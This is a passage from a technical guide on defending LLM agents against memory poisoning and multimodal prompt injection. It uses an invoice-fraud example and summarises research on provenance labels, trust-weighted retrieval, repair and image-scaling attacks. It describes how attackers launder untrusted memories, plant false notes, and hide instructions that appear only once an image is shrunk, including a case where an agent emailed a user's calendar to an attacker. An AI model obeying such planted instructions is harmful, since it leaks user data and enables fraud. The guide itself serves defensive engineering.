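|---|---|
| User intent | The clerk asked for a summary and did not ask to store anything |
| Source label | Untrusted, because outside email was in the input |
| Type and schema | Fails, because no field accepts an account number |
| Content screening | Passes, because the sentence contains no command |
| Hold or confirm | The gate refuses the entry and gives the clerk a task: phone Keller Bau on the number already on file |
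| Log | The email, the proposed entry, the refusal and the new task |

If Keller Bau confirms the change, the clerk updates the supplier's record, and the assistant still has no need to remember the number.

Without the gate, the false note could do harm even though the payment tool ignores account numbers from the model. A month later, the assistant might tell the clerk that the supplier's record is out of date, and a clerk who trusts the assistant might change the record to match the false note.

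The schema would also reject the entry if the clerk herself asked the assistant to remember it. Her request would pass the first two steps even if the number came from a forged letter.

A narrow schema makes the assistant less helpful. It will not learn that one supplier always sends two copies of each invoice unless someone adds a field for that. A broader schema would need more confirmations from the clerk, who already has to approve payments. Dash and colleagues recommend narrow write policies as the simplest first defence, based on the difference between OpenClaw and HERMES, but they did not test a gate of this kind.

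### How a source label gets lost

The second step works only if the label stays attached to the content whatever the agent does with it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways to launder an untrusted memory, which means making its origin look more trustworthy than it is.

The agent reads the false email and summarises it in a note: "Keller Bau changed banks in March." If the software labels notes by who wrote them, this one counts as the agent's own observation and has no link back to the email.

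The assistant saves the note as a file in the company's document system, which it treats as trusted. When it searches that system in a later session, it gets the note back as a trusted result.

Matching statements from several sources may all come from one person. If a fraudster makes the same claim in emails from three addresses and in an uploaded letter, software that counts matching statements will find four and treat the claim as confirmed.

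Two research designs are meant to prevent this. One records which entries each memory came from, and the other uses a memory's original source to limit what that memory may authorise.

### MemLineage's signed derivation records

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) gives every memory a digital signature, which identifies the registered writer that stored it, and a list of the earlier entries that influenced it. The signature covers both this list and the memory's trust label, so changing either one afterwards invalidates the signature.

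Each link to a parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the parent influenced the new entry. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so a higher number is less safe. The level of an entry c comes from its parents p:

level(c) = max level(p), over all parents p with weight w(p, c) > τ

The threshold τ determines which links count. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, software checks the trust level of each memory the action depends on and blocks the action if any of them is untrusted. The agent may still use untrusted memories to answer questions.

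Ouyang and Hou prove that an entry stays untrusted if a chain of links, each with a weight above τ, connects it to an untrusted source. The proof is a short induction, because the formula passes the label along one link at a time. The proof assumes that the system has detected every link and given it a weight above τ. If no parent passes the threshold, the system treats the entry as trusted.

That default can be exploited. Suppose a second model estimates the weights and its confidence falls with each rewriting, so the links in a chain get 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the untrusted label remains through four rewritings and disappears at the fifth, so a lower threshold is safer. Ouyang and Hou found that the label also disappears if the agent fails to record a parent, or if an attacker causes one link's weight to fall below the threshold.

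The paper offers stricter settings that close these gaps in its tests. One blocks sensitive actions based on a memory with no recorded parent, but it also blocks a legitimate reminder that the user stored directly. A simpler option for the weights, used in the main test, is to count everything the agent has just retrieved as a full parent, which amounts to the lowest-trust rule.

The main test is very artificial. It runs three scripted attacks without a language model and records each as a success or a failure. All three attacks succeed without a defence, two succeed with signatures alone, and none succeeds with MemLineage. This shows that the code follows its rules, but not how often an attack would succeed in real use.

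The tests with real models were small. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex summarised an outside document into memory and later recalled it. Without a defence, it carried out the action planted in the document in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage it never did, but with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 16 per cent.

### Authority tied to the original source

Louck's design does not try to estimate influence. A monitor outside the model labels each memory by the channel it arrived through, and the label fixes what the memory may do:

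| Origin | What the memory may do |
|---|---|
| User or trusted tool | Authorise an action |
| The agent's own notes | Inform an answer |
| Untrusted outside content | Nothing that has consequences |

The lowest-trust rule prevents the first two kinds of laundering because it applies to the agent's summaries and to the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input. The third kind fails because untrusted sources do not count as confirmation, however many there are.

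An untrusted value can support an action only if two independent trusted sources, such as an internal registry and a bank, confirm it, or if the user gives a single-use approval for that exact action. In Louck's tests, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96 to 77 per cent without confirmation by trusted sources.

Louck wrote a simplified model of the system, with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and used a program to check every state the model could reach. In this model, gates that rely on content or derivation links can be bypassed, and the safety rule fails if the software does not fix a memory entry's origin when the entry is written. With origin-bound authority, the rule held in all 3,270 reachable states. Louck extends this result to larger systems with a further machine check and an argument by hand, but there is not yet a complete machine-checked proof of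 the extension.

The result assumes that the monitor identifies every channel correctly, that the trusted sources are independent and that no attacker controls the user's approvals. The pre-filled prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons would break the first assumption in any product that labels them as the user's words.

Louck also tested the design on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often the attacker's action went ahead. The last column shows how often the agent took legitimate actions based on outside content without asking the user to confirm them, so a lower figure is safer.

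| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack | Unconfirmed actions run automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Derivation links | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Labels within one session only | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As with FIDES, the zeros for attacks depend on correct labels. The test software labels every memory with its correct origin, and a fixed rule then blocks the untrusted ones. The bottom-right zero also means the user had to approve every such action.

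The comparison with other designs is weaker evidence. The "derivation links" row is Louck's own imitation of MemLineage, and this imitation trusts an entry once its link is lost. MemLineage's simplest setting would probably have kept the link when the agent summarised a document. The row for labels within one session stands in for CaMeL and FIDES, but it assumes memory is clean, so it was bound to fail against poisoned memory.

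In a separate test with three models, Louck let the attacker control some of the trusted sources. The attack never succeeded when the attacker controlled one source, but it succeeded 67 per cent of the time with two independent ones. Requiring three confirmations brought the success rate back to zero. Two sources that share a provider should count as one, since a single break-in could compromise both.

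Louck's rule suits the invoice assistant better because it can't lose a label through a bad estimate of influence. Derivation records are still worth keeping, since they show which later notes came from a false one. Neither design stops a poisoned memory from influencing an answer. The assistant could still tell the clerk that Keller Bau has changed banks, so the gate should keep that note out of memory.

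### Separate stores and integrity codes

If a bad entry gets through, the damage depends on who shares the memory. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* advises dividing memory by session, user, customer organisation, agent or group, whichever suits the product. Software chooses the partition using the identities of the user and the session. Access rules then limit each agent to its own partitions, so a request for another user's memory fails even if the model has been tricked into making it.

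The invoice assistant should store each clerk's preferences separately. Notes about suppliers are more useful if all the clerks share them, but the company can divide them by supplier, so that an email from Keller Bau cannot affect what the assistant remembers about other suppliers. An agent that answers suppliers' questions should not be able to write to the notes that the payment agent reads.

With separate memories, the assistant cannot use what it learns from one clerk to help the others. AWS accepts shared memory if a team sets it up deliberately and names the agents that may use it. It also recommends alerts when an agent tries to read another partition or writes unusually often.

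AWS suggests adding an integrity code, called an HMAC, to sensitive records. Software computes the code from the record's content and a secret key when it stores the record, and computes it again when it reads the record back. If the two codes differ, someone changed the record without using the key. The agent therefore must not have access to the key.

AWS says these checks catch "poisoning attempts", but they do so only when an attacker alters a stored record directly. If the assistant accepts a false note from an email in the normal way, the software computes a valid code for it, and the note passes the check. Likewise, in MemLineage's test of signatures alone, signatures stopped the attack in which an unregistered writer planted the entry, but not the two in which the agent stored it through an accepted route.

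Checking the code on each record also does not detect when someone deletes a record or replaces it with an older version that had a valid code. Detecting those changes requires a separate log that nobody can edit. The gate's sixth step can provide this log if the memory service can add entries but not change or remove them.

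## Deciding which memories to use, and repairing a poisoned store

A write gate will let some false notes through, since even the best detector that Dash and colleagues tested missed about a third of the attacks on memory. An agent therefore also needs to check memories when it reads them, and the team needs a way to repair the store after a false note has done damage.

### What plain false statements cost

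*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured the harm from false notes that contain nothing suspicious. It used LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. The assistant must look for each answer in about 50 chat sessions, or roughly 115,000 tokens. Some questions ask for a single fact. Others need facts from several sessions, the order of events, or the latest version of something that changed. A few have no answer in the history, and the assistant should say so.

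The system tested was Aegis, an open-source memory product from Karunanidhi's own company. It stores each exchange between user and assistant as one memory, which gives about 250 memories per question. It then retrieves the 15 best matches, and a model either answers from those alone or abstains.

For 120 of the questions, another model wrote a plausible wrong answer and three short exchanges that assert it. For example, one user has 20 Spotify playlists, but in a planted exchange the assistant says there are 15. The model wrote each set in a single attempt, without testing it against the retrieval software. The 360 false memories made up 1.2 per cent of the store and cut accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. A false memory was the top match for every question, and three of the 15 retrieved memories were false.

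Aegis screens everything before storing it, and it refused none of the 360. The screening is not weak. With a language model as its last stage, it caught 83 per cent of the indirect injections in a standard test set and wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of harmless sentences that contain typical attack words. (The paper's summary gives 1.5 per cent, but that is the rate without the last stage, when the screening caught only 62 per cent.)

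Karunanidhi argues that a better filter would not have helped, because nothing in the sentence "You have 15 playlists" shows that it is false. The filter would need the real number, and if that were available, the assistant would not need the memory. The argument applies to any check based only on the text. A company can catch a false account number more easily than a false claim about what a user prefers, because it can compare the account number with an outside record.

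The attacker in this test knew the questions in advance, which is realistic for an assistant with a narrow job. The attack was otherwise about as simple as possible, so a determined attacker would probably do more damage.

### Ranking memories by trust

If the write gate cannot recognise a false statement, the retrieval software can at least prefer memories from trusted sources. Aegis ranks each memory m by a weighted sum:

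score(m) = wₛ × similarity(m) + wₜ × trust(m) + smaller terms

Similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question. Trust depends only on the channel the memory came through, and is 0 for untrusted content and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. Suppose an untrusted false memory competes with a trusted true one, and the smaller terms are equal. The false one ranks higher when

wₛ × similarity(false) > wₛ × similarity(true) + 0.7 × wₜ

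which is the same as

similarity(false) − similarity(true) > 0.7 × wₜ / wₛ

The right-hand side is the margin, the largest lead in similarity that the trust term can cancel out. Aegis shipped with wₛ = 0.60 and wₜ = 0.15, for a margin of 0.175. The false memories reused the question's wording, which gave them a similarity lead of 0.32 over the genuine evidence, too large for the trust term to cancel out. Karunanidhi had picked the weight by intuition and worked out the margin only afterwards.

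He then changed the weights to wₛ = 0.45 and wₜ = 0.35, which raised the margin to 0.544. He also built two more versions of the store. One contains the false statements and a lot of harmless untrusted content. The other contains no false statements, but the evidence needed for the answers comes through an untrusted channel.

| Store | Weight on trust | Correct answers out of 120 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
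| Clean | – | 102 | 0.8500 |
| False statements added | None | 36 | 0.3000 |
| False statements added | 0.15 | 38 | 0.3167 |
| False statements added | 0.35 | 57 | 0.4750 |
| False statements and harmless untrusted content | None | 38 | 0.3167 |
| False statements and harmless untrusted content | 0.35 | 84 | 0.7000 |
| No false statements, evidence untrusted | None | 103 | 0.8583 |
| No false statements, evidence untrusted | 0.35 | 5 | 0.0417 |

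The shipped weight gained two questions, which could easily be chance. The larger weight clearly helped, and it still worked when about 94 per cent of the untrusted content was harmless, with a rise from 0.3167 to 0.7000. But none of that harmless content held an answer, so ranking it lower also removed distractions. Karunanidhi therefore treats 0.7000 as an upper limit on the benefit.

The last row shows that with the larger weight, no honest but untrusted evidence was retrieved for any question. An untrusted memory gets at most 0.45 from similarity, even if it matches perfectly. A trusted memory gets 0.245 from trust alone, so it needs a similarity of only about 0.46 to score higher. In 250 exchanges with the same user, enough trusted memories reach that level to fill all 15 places. The assistant nearly always abstained instead of inventing an answer, so the user loses the memory but is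 rarely misled.

Few systems get all their evidence from untrusted sources, and the loss is roughly proportional to the untrusted share. If a tenth of the evidence is untrusted, about a tenth of the answers disappear. The invoice assistant would lose far more, since most of its notes come from suppliers' emails.

The penalty may even suppress honest content more than hostile content. At the larger weight, false statements still took up 8.8 per cent of the retrieved places in the original test, while genuine untrusted evidence took up none in the last test. This is probably because only the false statements copied the question's wording.

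Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of this weight is right, and proposes reserving some of the retrieved places for untrusted content while limiting how many it can fill. He has not built this. His figures suggest that the limit would have to be chosen carefully. The false statements took three of the 15 places, so a limit of three would have let them all in, and a limit of one would probably have let in the false statement that best matched the question. The answering model would also need to be told which memories are untrusted. All the results come from one memory system, one similarity measure and one answering model, but the arithmetic holds for any system that adds trust to similarity in this way.

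### Trust scores that fade with age

Another approach scores each memory when the agent stores it and lowers the score as the memory ages. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests this on an agent that answers questions about hospital records and keeps past queries as examples. The attacker is an ordinary user who plants notes claiming that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number.

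Each possible memory entry gets a score between 0 and 1. A guard model helps set the score by judging whether the agent's output is safe and relevant. Software also looks for phrases typical of the attack and compares the agent's answer with the correct one, although a system in real use would not have the correct answer. The agent stores only high-scoring entries. At retrieval, software reduces each score according to the entry's age and ignores entries that fall below a threshold.

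The defence failed in opposite ways with the two models tested. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidate memories, including harmless ones, which left the agent with no memories. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, including 54 poisoned ones, and gave all 82 a score of 1.0. Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of them, because the score measured the model's confidence, which was high even when the model was wrong.

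Lowering scores with age does not fix this. If scores halve every 90 days, a poisoned entry that starts at 1.0 stays above 0.5 for three months, and good notes from the same day decay at the same rate. The attacker can also plant the entry again. Decay is better suited to facts that go out of date, though an explicit expiry date is more precise even for those. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's document with a payment procedure valid only until 30 June. If the agent stores the procedure without the date, it may pay an obsolete account in July.

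Sunil and colleagues also found that genuine memories offer some protection. The attack worked 62 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini when the memory was empty, but less than 7 per cent when it already held six genuine entries, two of them about the same patient. When the agent retrieved ten memories instead of three, the rate rose to 38 per cent. In this test the planted notes also mentioned a second patient's number, which made them a poorer match for the question. Karunanidhi's false statements did not have this weakness, and 250 genuine memories did not keep them out. A team should therefore retrieve no more memories than a task needs, but should not rely on good memories to keep out bad ones.

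### Filtering what retrieval returns

A filter can instead check each memory after retrieval, when the question is known. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a version in which a model drops a memory if it is irrelevant to the question, contains an instruction, or comes from an untrusted source and makes a claim that nobody can verify. The last rule could catch plain false statements, but it would also drop many legitimate notes from email, which is much the same drawback as a large trust weight has.

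*PerMIT* (2026) keeps the untrusted memories but has a quarantined model read them, so their text never enters the main agent's context. This extends the two-model design to memory, with the same strengths and limits.

#### What memory defences cost when nobody is attacking

Most of what an agent reads contains no attack, but every defence has to process all of it. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the downsides of this, using conversations without attacks. The test used the first 150 turns of five long conversations from LoCoMo, another memory benchmark, with 255 questions about them. It ran each defence three times with the same answering model, memory system and grading.

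Bhowmik tried four simple defences. Sanitisation blocks turns that contain any of eight phrase patterns typical of injections. Provenance checking blocks turns that did not come from the user. Anomaly detection uses a model to judge whether each turn is suspicious before storing anything from it. A reranker uses a model to judge whether to trust each retrieved memory.

| Defence | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Extra tokens | Wrongly blocked |
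|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 | Includes zero | 0% | None |
| Provenance checking | +0.8 | Includes zero | 0% | None |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | +0.4 to +9.1 | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Reranker | +0.6 | −2.6 to +3.8 | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories judged |
| All four | +4.7 | +0.1 to +9.4 | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories |

None of the defences measurably reduced accuracy, though the test could have missed a loss of one or two points. The gain from anomaly detection is probably not real. Anomaly detection blocked one turn in each of three conversations, and a blocked turn changes what the memory system extracts from later turns. Accuracy in a single conversation shifted by as much as 9 points even under a defence that blocked nothing.

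The reranker dropped at least one memory for 14.9 per cent of the questions, which the accuracy score does not show. An annotator reviewed 50 of the dropped memories, with Bhowmik deciding four unclear cases, and found that only two should have been dropped. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but losing them made a right answer wrong in only three cases. If the invoice assistant retrieved ten notes for each of forty invoices, a filter with this error rate would withhold about nine notes, nearly all of them sound.

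The reranker saw only a short extracted note, without the question or the conversation the note came from. Bhowmik suggests supplying both, which would use more tokens and has not been tried. An earlier version of the study attributed a 4.4-point drop in accuracy to the reranker, but about two-thirds of the drop came from testing the reranker on a different model from the baseline. A team measuring a defence should therefore use the same answering model with and without it.

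The zeros for provenance checking mean very little because LoCoMo does not record where a turn came from, so the software treated every turn as the user's and had nothing to block. Provenance checking blocks useful content only when some of that content is untrusted, and Karunanidhi's last test shows how large that loss can be.

### Checking just before an action

Chen and colleagues tested 310 planted memories on each of 24 combinations of agent, memory system and language model. On average, the false memory was in the store in 84.2 per cent of cases, and the agent recalled it in 76.1 per cent. The agent based a decision on the memory in 53.7 per cent of cases, and the attack led to a harmful result, such as a data leak, in 50.3 per cent. When an agent based a decision on a false memory, harm followed more than nine times in ten.

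A check at that last point examines the proposed action and does not need to recognise the memory as false. It can use the memory's origin instead. *MAP-Graph* (2026), for example, calculates a memory's trust from its whole recorded ancestry and uses the result to decide whether to allow an action. Origin is not enough if an attacker controls a trusted writer, because, as *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) notes, a hijacked plug-in can give its false entries valid signatures. For important details, the software should therefore compare the action with a record outside memory, as the payment system does when it takes the account number from the supplier's record.

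The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it judges | Main weakness | Cost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust term in the ranking | The memory's source | Either too weak or shuts out all untrusted content | Up to all answers that depend on untrusted evidence |
| Trust score with decay | A model's confidence, and age | A confident mistake gets full marks | One model stored nothing at all |
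| Filter at retrieval | The memory's text, and sometimes its source | A plausible false statement looks like a true one | 3% more tokens, with memories withheld from 15% of questions |
| Check before an action | The action, against an outside record | Does not cover answers that a person acts on | Not measured in Bhowmik's test |

The invoice assistant should rely mainly on the last method, since the company already keeps the records that method needs. Retrieval can then be fairly permissive, and the assistant can show the clerk each untrusted note with its sender and date.

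### What is known about repair

Little research exists on repairing memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that only 27 of 435 works on agents with persistent memory offered any way to roll back, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. Two other papers from 2026 do measure how often recovery succeeds.

Chen and colleagues asked each poisoned agent to compare its memory with the authoritative files and to delete or correct only what was unsafe. The agents removed the false memory in 86.3 per cent of cases, but kept all the required good memories in only 62.5 per cent. They did both in 56.1 per cent. One memory system, A-MEM, had both the best result of the 24 combinations (93 per cent) and the worst (21 per cent), depending on the agent and model used with it. An agent that reports a successful clean-up may therefore also have deleted good memories.

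*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) compared seven automatic repair procedures on a store with 30 planted entries. The score combines the share of poison removed, the share of good memories kept and how well the store resists the poison coming back. Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. The best procedure deleted everything from untrusted sources and scored 0.64. A set of content detectors scored 0.036, for the same reason that Aegis's screening failed. When a trusted entry mixed a useful fact with a hostile instruction, no procedure could remove the instruction and keep the fact, so a person has to review such entries. The test is small, and Munirathinam developed both the benchmark and the memory format that did best on it.

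Finding the poisoned entry seems to be harder than removing its effect. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the entry and running retrieval again corrected more than 90 per cent of the poisoned answers at the first three difficulty levels. But the researchers already knew which entry to delete, while a company has to work that out from its logs.

### Repairing the invoice assistant's memory

Suppose the team adds a memory field for each supplier's billing contact, to save the clerk time.

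| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 March | An email in Keller Bau's name gives a new contact and phone number. The assistant stores them as note 118. |
| 10 March | The assistant condenses its notes on Keller Bau into a summary, note 131, which includes the number. |
| 12 March | The assistant saves a list of supplier contacts as a file for the accounts team. |
| 17 March | A letter announces a new bank account. The clerk asks the assistant for Keller Bau's number and calls it. The thief confirms the account, and she updates the supplier's record. |
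| 20 March | The company pays €4,900 into the thief's account. |
| 2 April | The real Keller Bau asks for its money. |

The payment passed every software check because the account number matched the record. On 2 April the company should first call its bank and stop all payments to that account. The repair then has six steps.

1. **Find the first bad entry.** Staff start from the harm and work backwards, from the payment to the changed record, the phone call, note 131, note 118 and finally the email. If they stop at note 131, where the clerk's answer came from, the original note survives. They also look for anything else from the same sender.

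2. **Trace what came from it.** From note 118 they work forwards to every summary, file, answer and decision that used it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that deleting only the visible entry leaves traces in summaries, search indexes and copies, from which the false content can return. Here the contact list is such a copy.

3. **Quarantine before deleting.** Staff move both notes and the list to a place the assistant cannot read. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) advises recording how the items are connected before anyone deletes them, because deletion can destroy the evidence. The email also goes into quarantine, or the assistant may read it again and propose the same note.

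4. **Restore the good content.** Going back to a copy of the memory from 2 March would lose every good note since then. It is better to rebuild note 131 from its other sources and leave the rest of the store alone. Deleting everything untrusted, the best procedure in Munirathinam's test, would remove most of what this assistant knows. Staff also restore the previous account number in the supplier's record, after confirming it with Keller Bau on a number that predates the email.

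5. **Re-run affected decisions.** Software lists every answer, payment proposal and record change that used a quarantined item. It runs each one again on the restored memory, with the email and payment tools switched off, and sends any that come out differently to the clerk. The list should include decisions not to act, such as holding an invoice. Someone also asks for Keller Bau's phone number in a new session to check that the false one does not come back.

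6. **Tell the people affected.** These include the clerk, everyone who opened the contact list, and Keller Bau. The message should give the false number, the dates when the assistant was using it, and what to check. A colleague who copied it into her own phone cannot correct it if she hears only that the assistant's memory has been updated.

#### The log this needs

The write gate logs a note only when it is stored. Tracing the note's later effects also requires a record of each time the agent read it and what the agent did next. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists most of the fields to record for retrieval, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* lists most of those needed to close an incident.

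| Event | Fields to record | Use in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Memory write | Entry number and version, time, exact content, source message, earlier entries used, gate's decision, approver | Links note 118 to the email, and note 131 to note 118 |
| Retrieval | Question, entries returned, their sources and match scores, whether each was still valid | Shows that the clerk's answer came from note 131 |
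| Answer or action | Session and user, entries in the model's input, tool call with its exact values, files written | Finds the contact list and everyone who received the number |
| Change to a company record | Old and new values, who changed them, how they confirmed the change | Shows which number the clerk called |
| Repair | Incident number, items removed and why, stores and derived items checked, tests run, stores nobody could check, remaining matches | Shows what may still be contaminated |

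The team should keep the write record for as long as the note, or anything derived from it, still exists. In this case, 30 days passed between the email and the complaint, so a company that deleted its write records after two weeks could not have traced the number to its source. Only a few staff should be able to read the record, because it contains the text of private messages.

The phone call took place outside the software, so no memory log would include it. The form for changing a supplier's account should therefore ask the clerk which number she called. Software can compare that number with the one in the supplier's record and refuse the change if they differ, which would have stopped this fraud on 17 March.

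## Checking images, audio, video and documents before a model reads them

The false phone number for Keller Bau arrived as plain text in an email. Most invoices arrive as scans, photographs or PDF files, which can do harm in more ways. Media validation means checking an image, recording, video or document for safety and authenticity before the system relies on it. On the safety side there are three dangers:

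- **The file exploits the software that opens it.** A malformed picture triggers a flaw in the decoding program, and the attacker's code runs on the company's server. This can happen before any model is involved.
- **The file carries instructions to the model.** The hidden line of white type on an invoice is one example.
- **Someone has altered the file so that the model misreads it.** The clerk sees €4,900 and the model reads €9,400, although the file contains no instruction.

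A virus scanner may catch the malformed picture, but it will pass the other two files because they are technically harmless.

### The pipeline in order

1. **Verify the type from the content.** The sender chooses the file name, so it proves nothing. Most formats begin with a fixed sequence of bytes, and software can compare these with a short list of formats the feature needs. The invoice assistant needs PDF, JPEG and PNG. A supplier who sends a phone photo in some other format will have to send it again.

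2. **Limit size, dimensions, duration and page count.** A small compressed file can expand enormously. A picture of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels takes up 2.7 gigabytes of memory once decoded, even if the file is only a few megabytes. Some genuine documents will exceed the limits, and software should send those to the clerk whole. If it cut off the last pages instead, the clerk and the model would be reading different documents.

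3. **Decode in an isolated process.** Decoders are complicated programs that handle data from strangers. In September 2023 Google fixed a flaw in libwebp, the library that Chrome and many other programs use to open WebP images. A crafted image could make the library write outside the memory reserved for it, and attackers were already using the flaw. The decoder should therefore run without network access or passwords, with limits on memory and time, and return only pixels or sound samples. Starting a new process for each file is slower, but it prevents one file from tampering with the next. Isolation only limits the damage, so the team still has to install updates promptly.

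4. **Strip metadata and hidden layers.** Schneider (2026), in *Multimodal prompt injection*, warns that attackers can put instructions in the descriptive fields of image and audio files, which most viewers do not display. For a PDF, the simplest method is to draw each page as a picture and discard the rest. This can lose useful information. Phone photos record their rotation in metadata, so software has to rotate them first. Some European e-invoices include their figures as an attached data file, which the accounts system may need to read separately.

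5. **Re-encode the file.** Software writes a new file from the decoded pixels or samples, which leaves behind malformed structures and any data appended to the original. The new file also lacks the original's digital signature, so the original should stay in quarantine for the check on where it came from.

6. **Extract text and speech, and label them untrusted.** Optical character recognition (OCR) reads text from pictures, and speech recognition does the same for recordings. Detectors can then screen the result, and the untrusted label limits which actions it can lead to. Both methods make mistakes, so the clerk still needs to see the page.

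7. **Pass on exactly the version that the software inspected.** Software records a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the new file, and sends the model only a file with that hash. If the model's provider shrinks large pictures, the company should shrink them itself before inspecting them. A dense page may then be too coarse to read and have to go in as several pieces.

Each step helps with some dangers and not others:

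| Check | Exploits the software | Instructs the model | Makes the model misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and size limits | Stops some | No | Reduces how far software must shrink a picture |
| Isolated decoding | Limits the damage | No | No |
| Removing metadata and hidden layers | Stops some | Stops hidden text | Stops false embedded text |
| Re-encoding | Protects programs that open the new file | Only text outside the picture | Weakens some pixel changes |
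| Extracting and screening text | No | Catches some written or spoken commands | No |
| Passing on the inspected version | No | Stops text that only a later conversion would reveal | Stops changes that only a later conversion would reveal |
| Comparing payment details with company records | No | Stops a wrong account or price | Stops a wrong account or price |

### When the clerk and the model see different pictures

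Software often shrinks a large picture before giving it to a model. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker alters the picture so that the shrunken version shows something else. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) demonstrated such attacks on image services from Microsoft, Baidu and other cloud providers.

When software reduces a scan to a quarter of its width and height, each block of 4 × 4 pixels becomes one pixel. Nearest-neighbour sampling copies just one of the 16. An attacker who knows which one it copies can control the whole reduced picture by changing one pixel in 16. At full size, the changes are scattered specks that a person can easily overlook.

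Averaging over the area uses all 16 pixels. If white is 255 and black is 0, a white block with one black pixel becomes:

- nearest-neighbour sampling, if it copies the black pixel: 0, which is black
- averaging: (15 × 255 + 0) / 16 ≈ 239, which is a very pale grey

To turn the averaged pixel black, the attacker has to blacken the entire block, and the clerk would then see the black in the full-size image too.

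Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give a general limit. If software shrinks a picture by a factor β in each direction, and its method looks at σ pixels in each direction around every sampling point, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most

r ≤ σ² / β²

When an image is reduced fourfold in each dimension, nearest-neighbour scaling uses 1/16 of its pixels (kernel width σ = 1) and bilinear scaling uses 1/4 (σ = 2). Bicubic scaling (σ = 4) can use every pixel at that ratio, but an attacker can send a larger picture to force a greater reduction. At an eightfold reduction, bicubic scaling uses at most a quarter of the pixels. Area averaging avoids this problem because its kernel width grows with the scaling ratio β.

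Quiring and colleagues tested common image libraries on photographs, asking 36 people to look for hidden pictures. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, people missed most attack images when the images were to be shrunk more than fivefold. They always noticed the attacks with Pillow, which widens the kernel (σ) for its bilinear and bicubic methods. The researchers also designed attacks specifically against area averaging. These always produced the attacker's picture after shrinking, but the picture was also always visible at full size.

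Averaging can blur detail, so Quiring and colleagues instead replace each pixel that the scaling method would use with the median of its neighbours. With this filter, an older image classifier still gave the same answer for about 99 per cent of unaltered photographs, but that is little evidence that small print stays legible. *Decamouflage* (2020) argues that the filter can reduce image quality, and *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) describes ways to get around the defences.

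#### From misread photographs to stolen calendars

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) used this method for prompt injection. In the demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When software shrank the picture, an instruction appeared in it, and the model followed it by emailing the user's calendar data to the attacker. The assistant showed no preview of the shrunken picture and was set to approve every tool call to Zapier, a connected service, automatically.

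Trail of Bits, a security company, also got the attack to work on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio and the agent service Genspark. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so even a careful user would not have seen the instruction. The company did not report success rates. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report success rates of 87 to 91 per cent for a version that adjusts the picture after each response. This evidence is weak because they tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash on 20 pictures, and their abstract gives a different figure, 84.5 per cent.

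Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking them. If software has to shrink a picture, it should show the user the result. A user who looks at it then sees the same picture as the model, whatever the scaling method. The company also advises requiring the user's confirmation before text in a picture can start a sensitive tool call.

According to AllMind, which summarises press reports, Google acknowledged the research but said the risk depends on a user switching off safeguards. But Trail of Bits had used the default configuration for Zapier. None of the vendors seems to have announced a change to how it scales images.

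#### Words that survive averaging

Averaging works against attacks that hide a picture in a few pixels. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) instead generate textures, such as foliage or woven cloth, in which broad patches of light and dark form letters. The fine texture hides the letters at full size, but shrinking the image blurs the texture and reveals them, much as squinting does.

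Researchers tested 300 pictures on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. An attack succeeded if the model did not report the hidden instruction in the 512-pixel picture but did report it in a smaller copy.

| Size after shrinking | Reduction | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 times | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 times | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 times | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 times | 5.60% |

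An agent can notice an instruction in an image without following it. When Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages, an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash noticed the instruction 68 per cent of the time but took a harmful action in 4.0 per cent of cases, compared with 2.3 per cent in the baseline. For GPT-4o the figures were 30, 3.7 and 1.7 per cent.

A separate test of defences used Qwen2.5-VL, a smaller open model:

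| Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Area averaging | 68% | 67% |
| Median filter | 68% | 67% |
| JPEG compression, then averaging | 68% | 69% |
| Blurring | 68% | 67% |
| Random masking | 68% | 68% |
| ScaleGuard | 61.4% | 24.3% |
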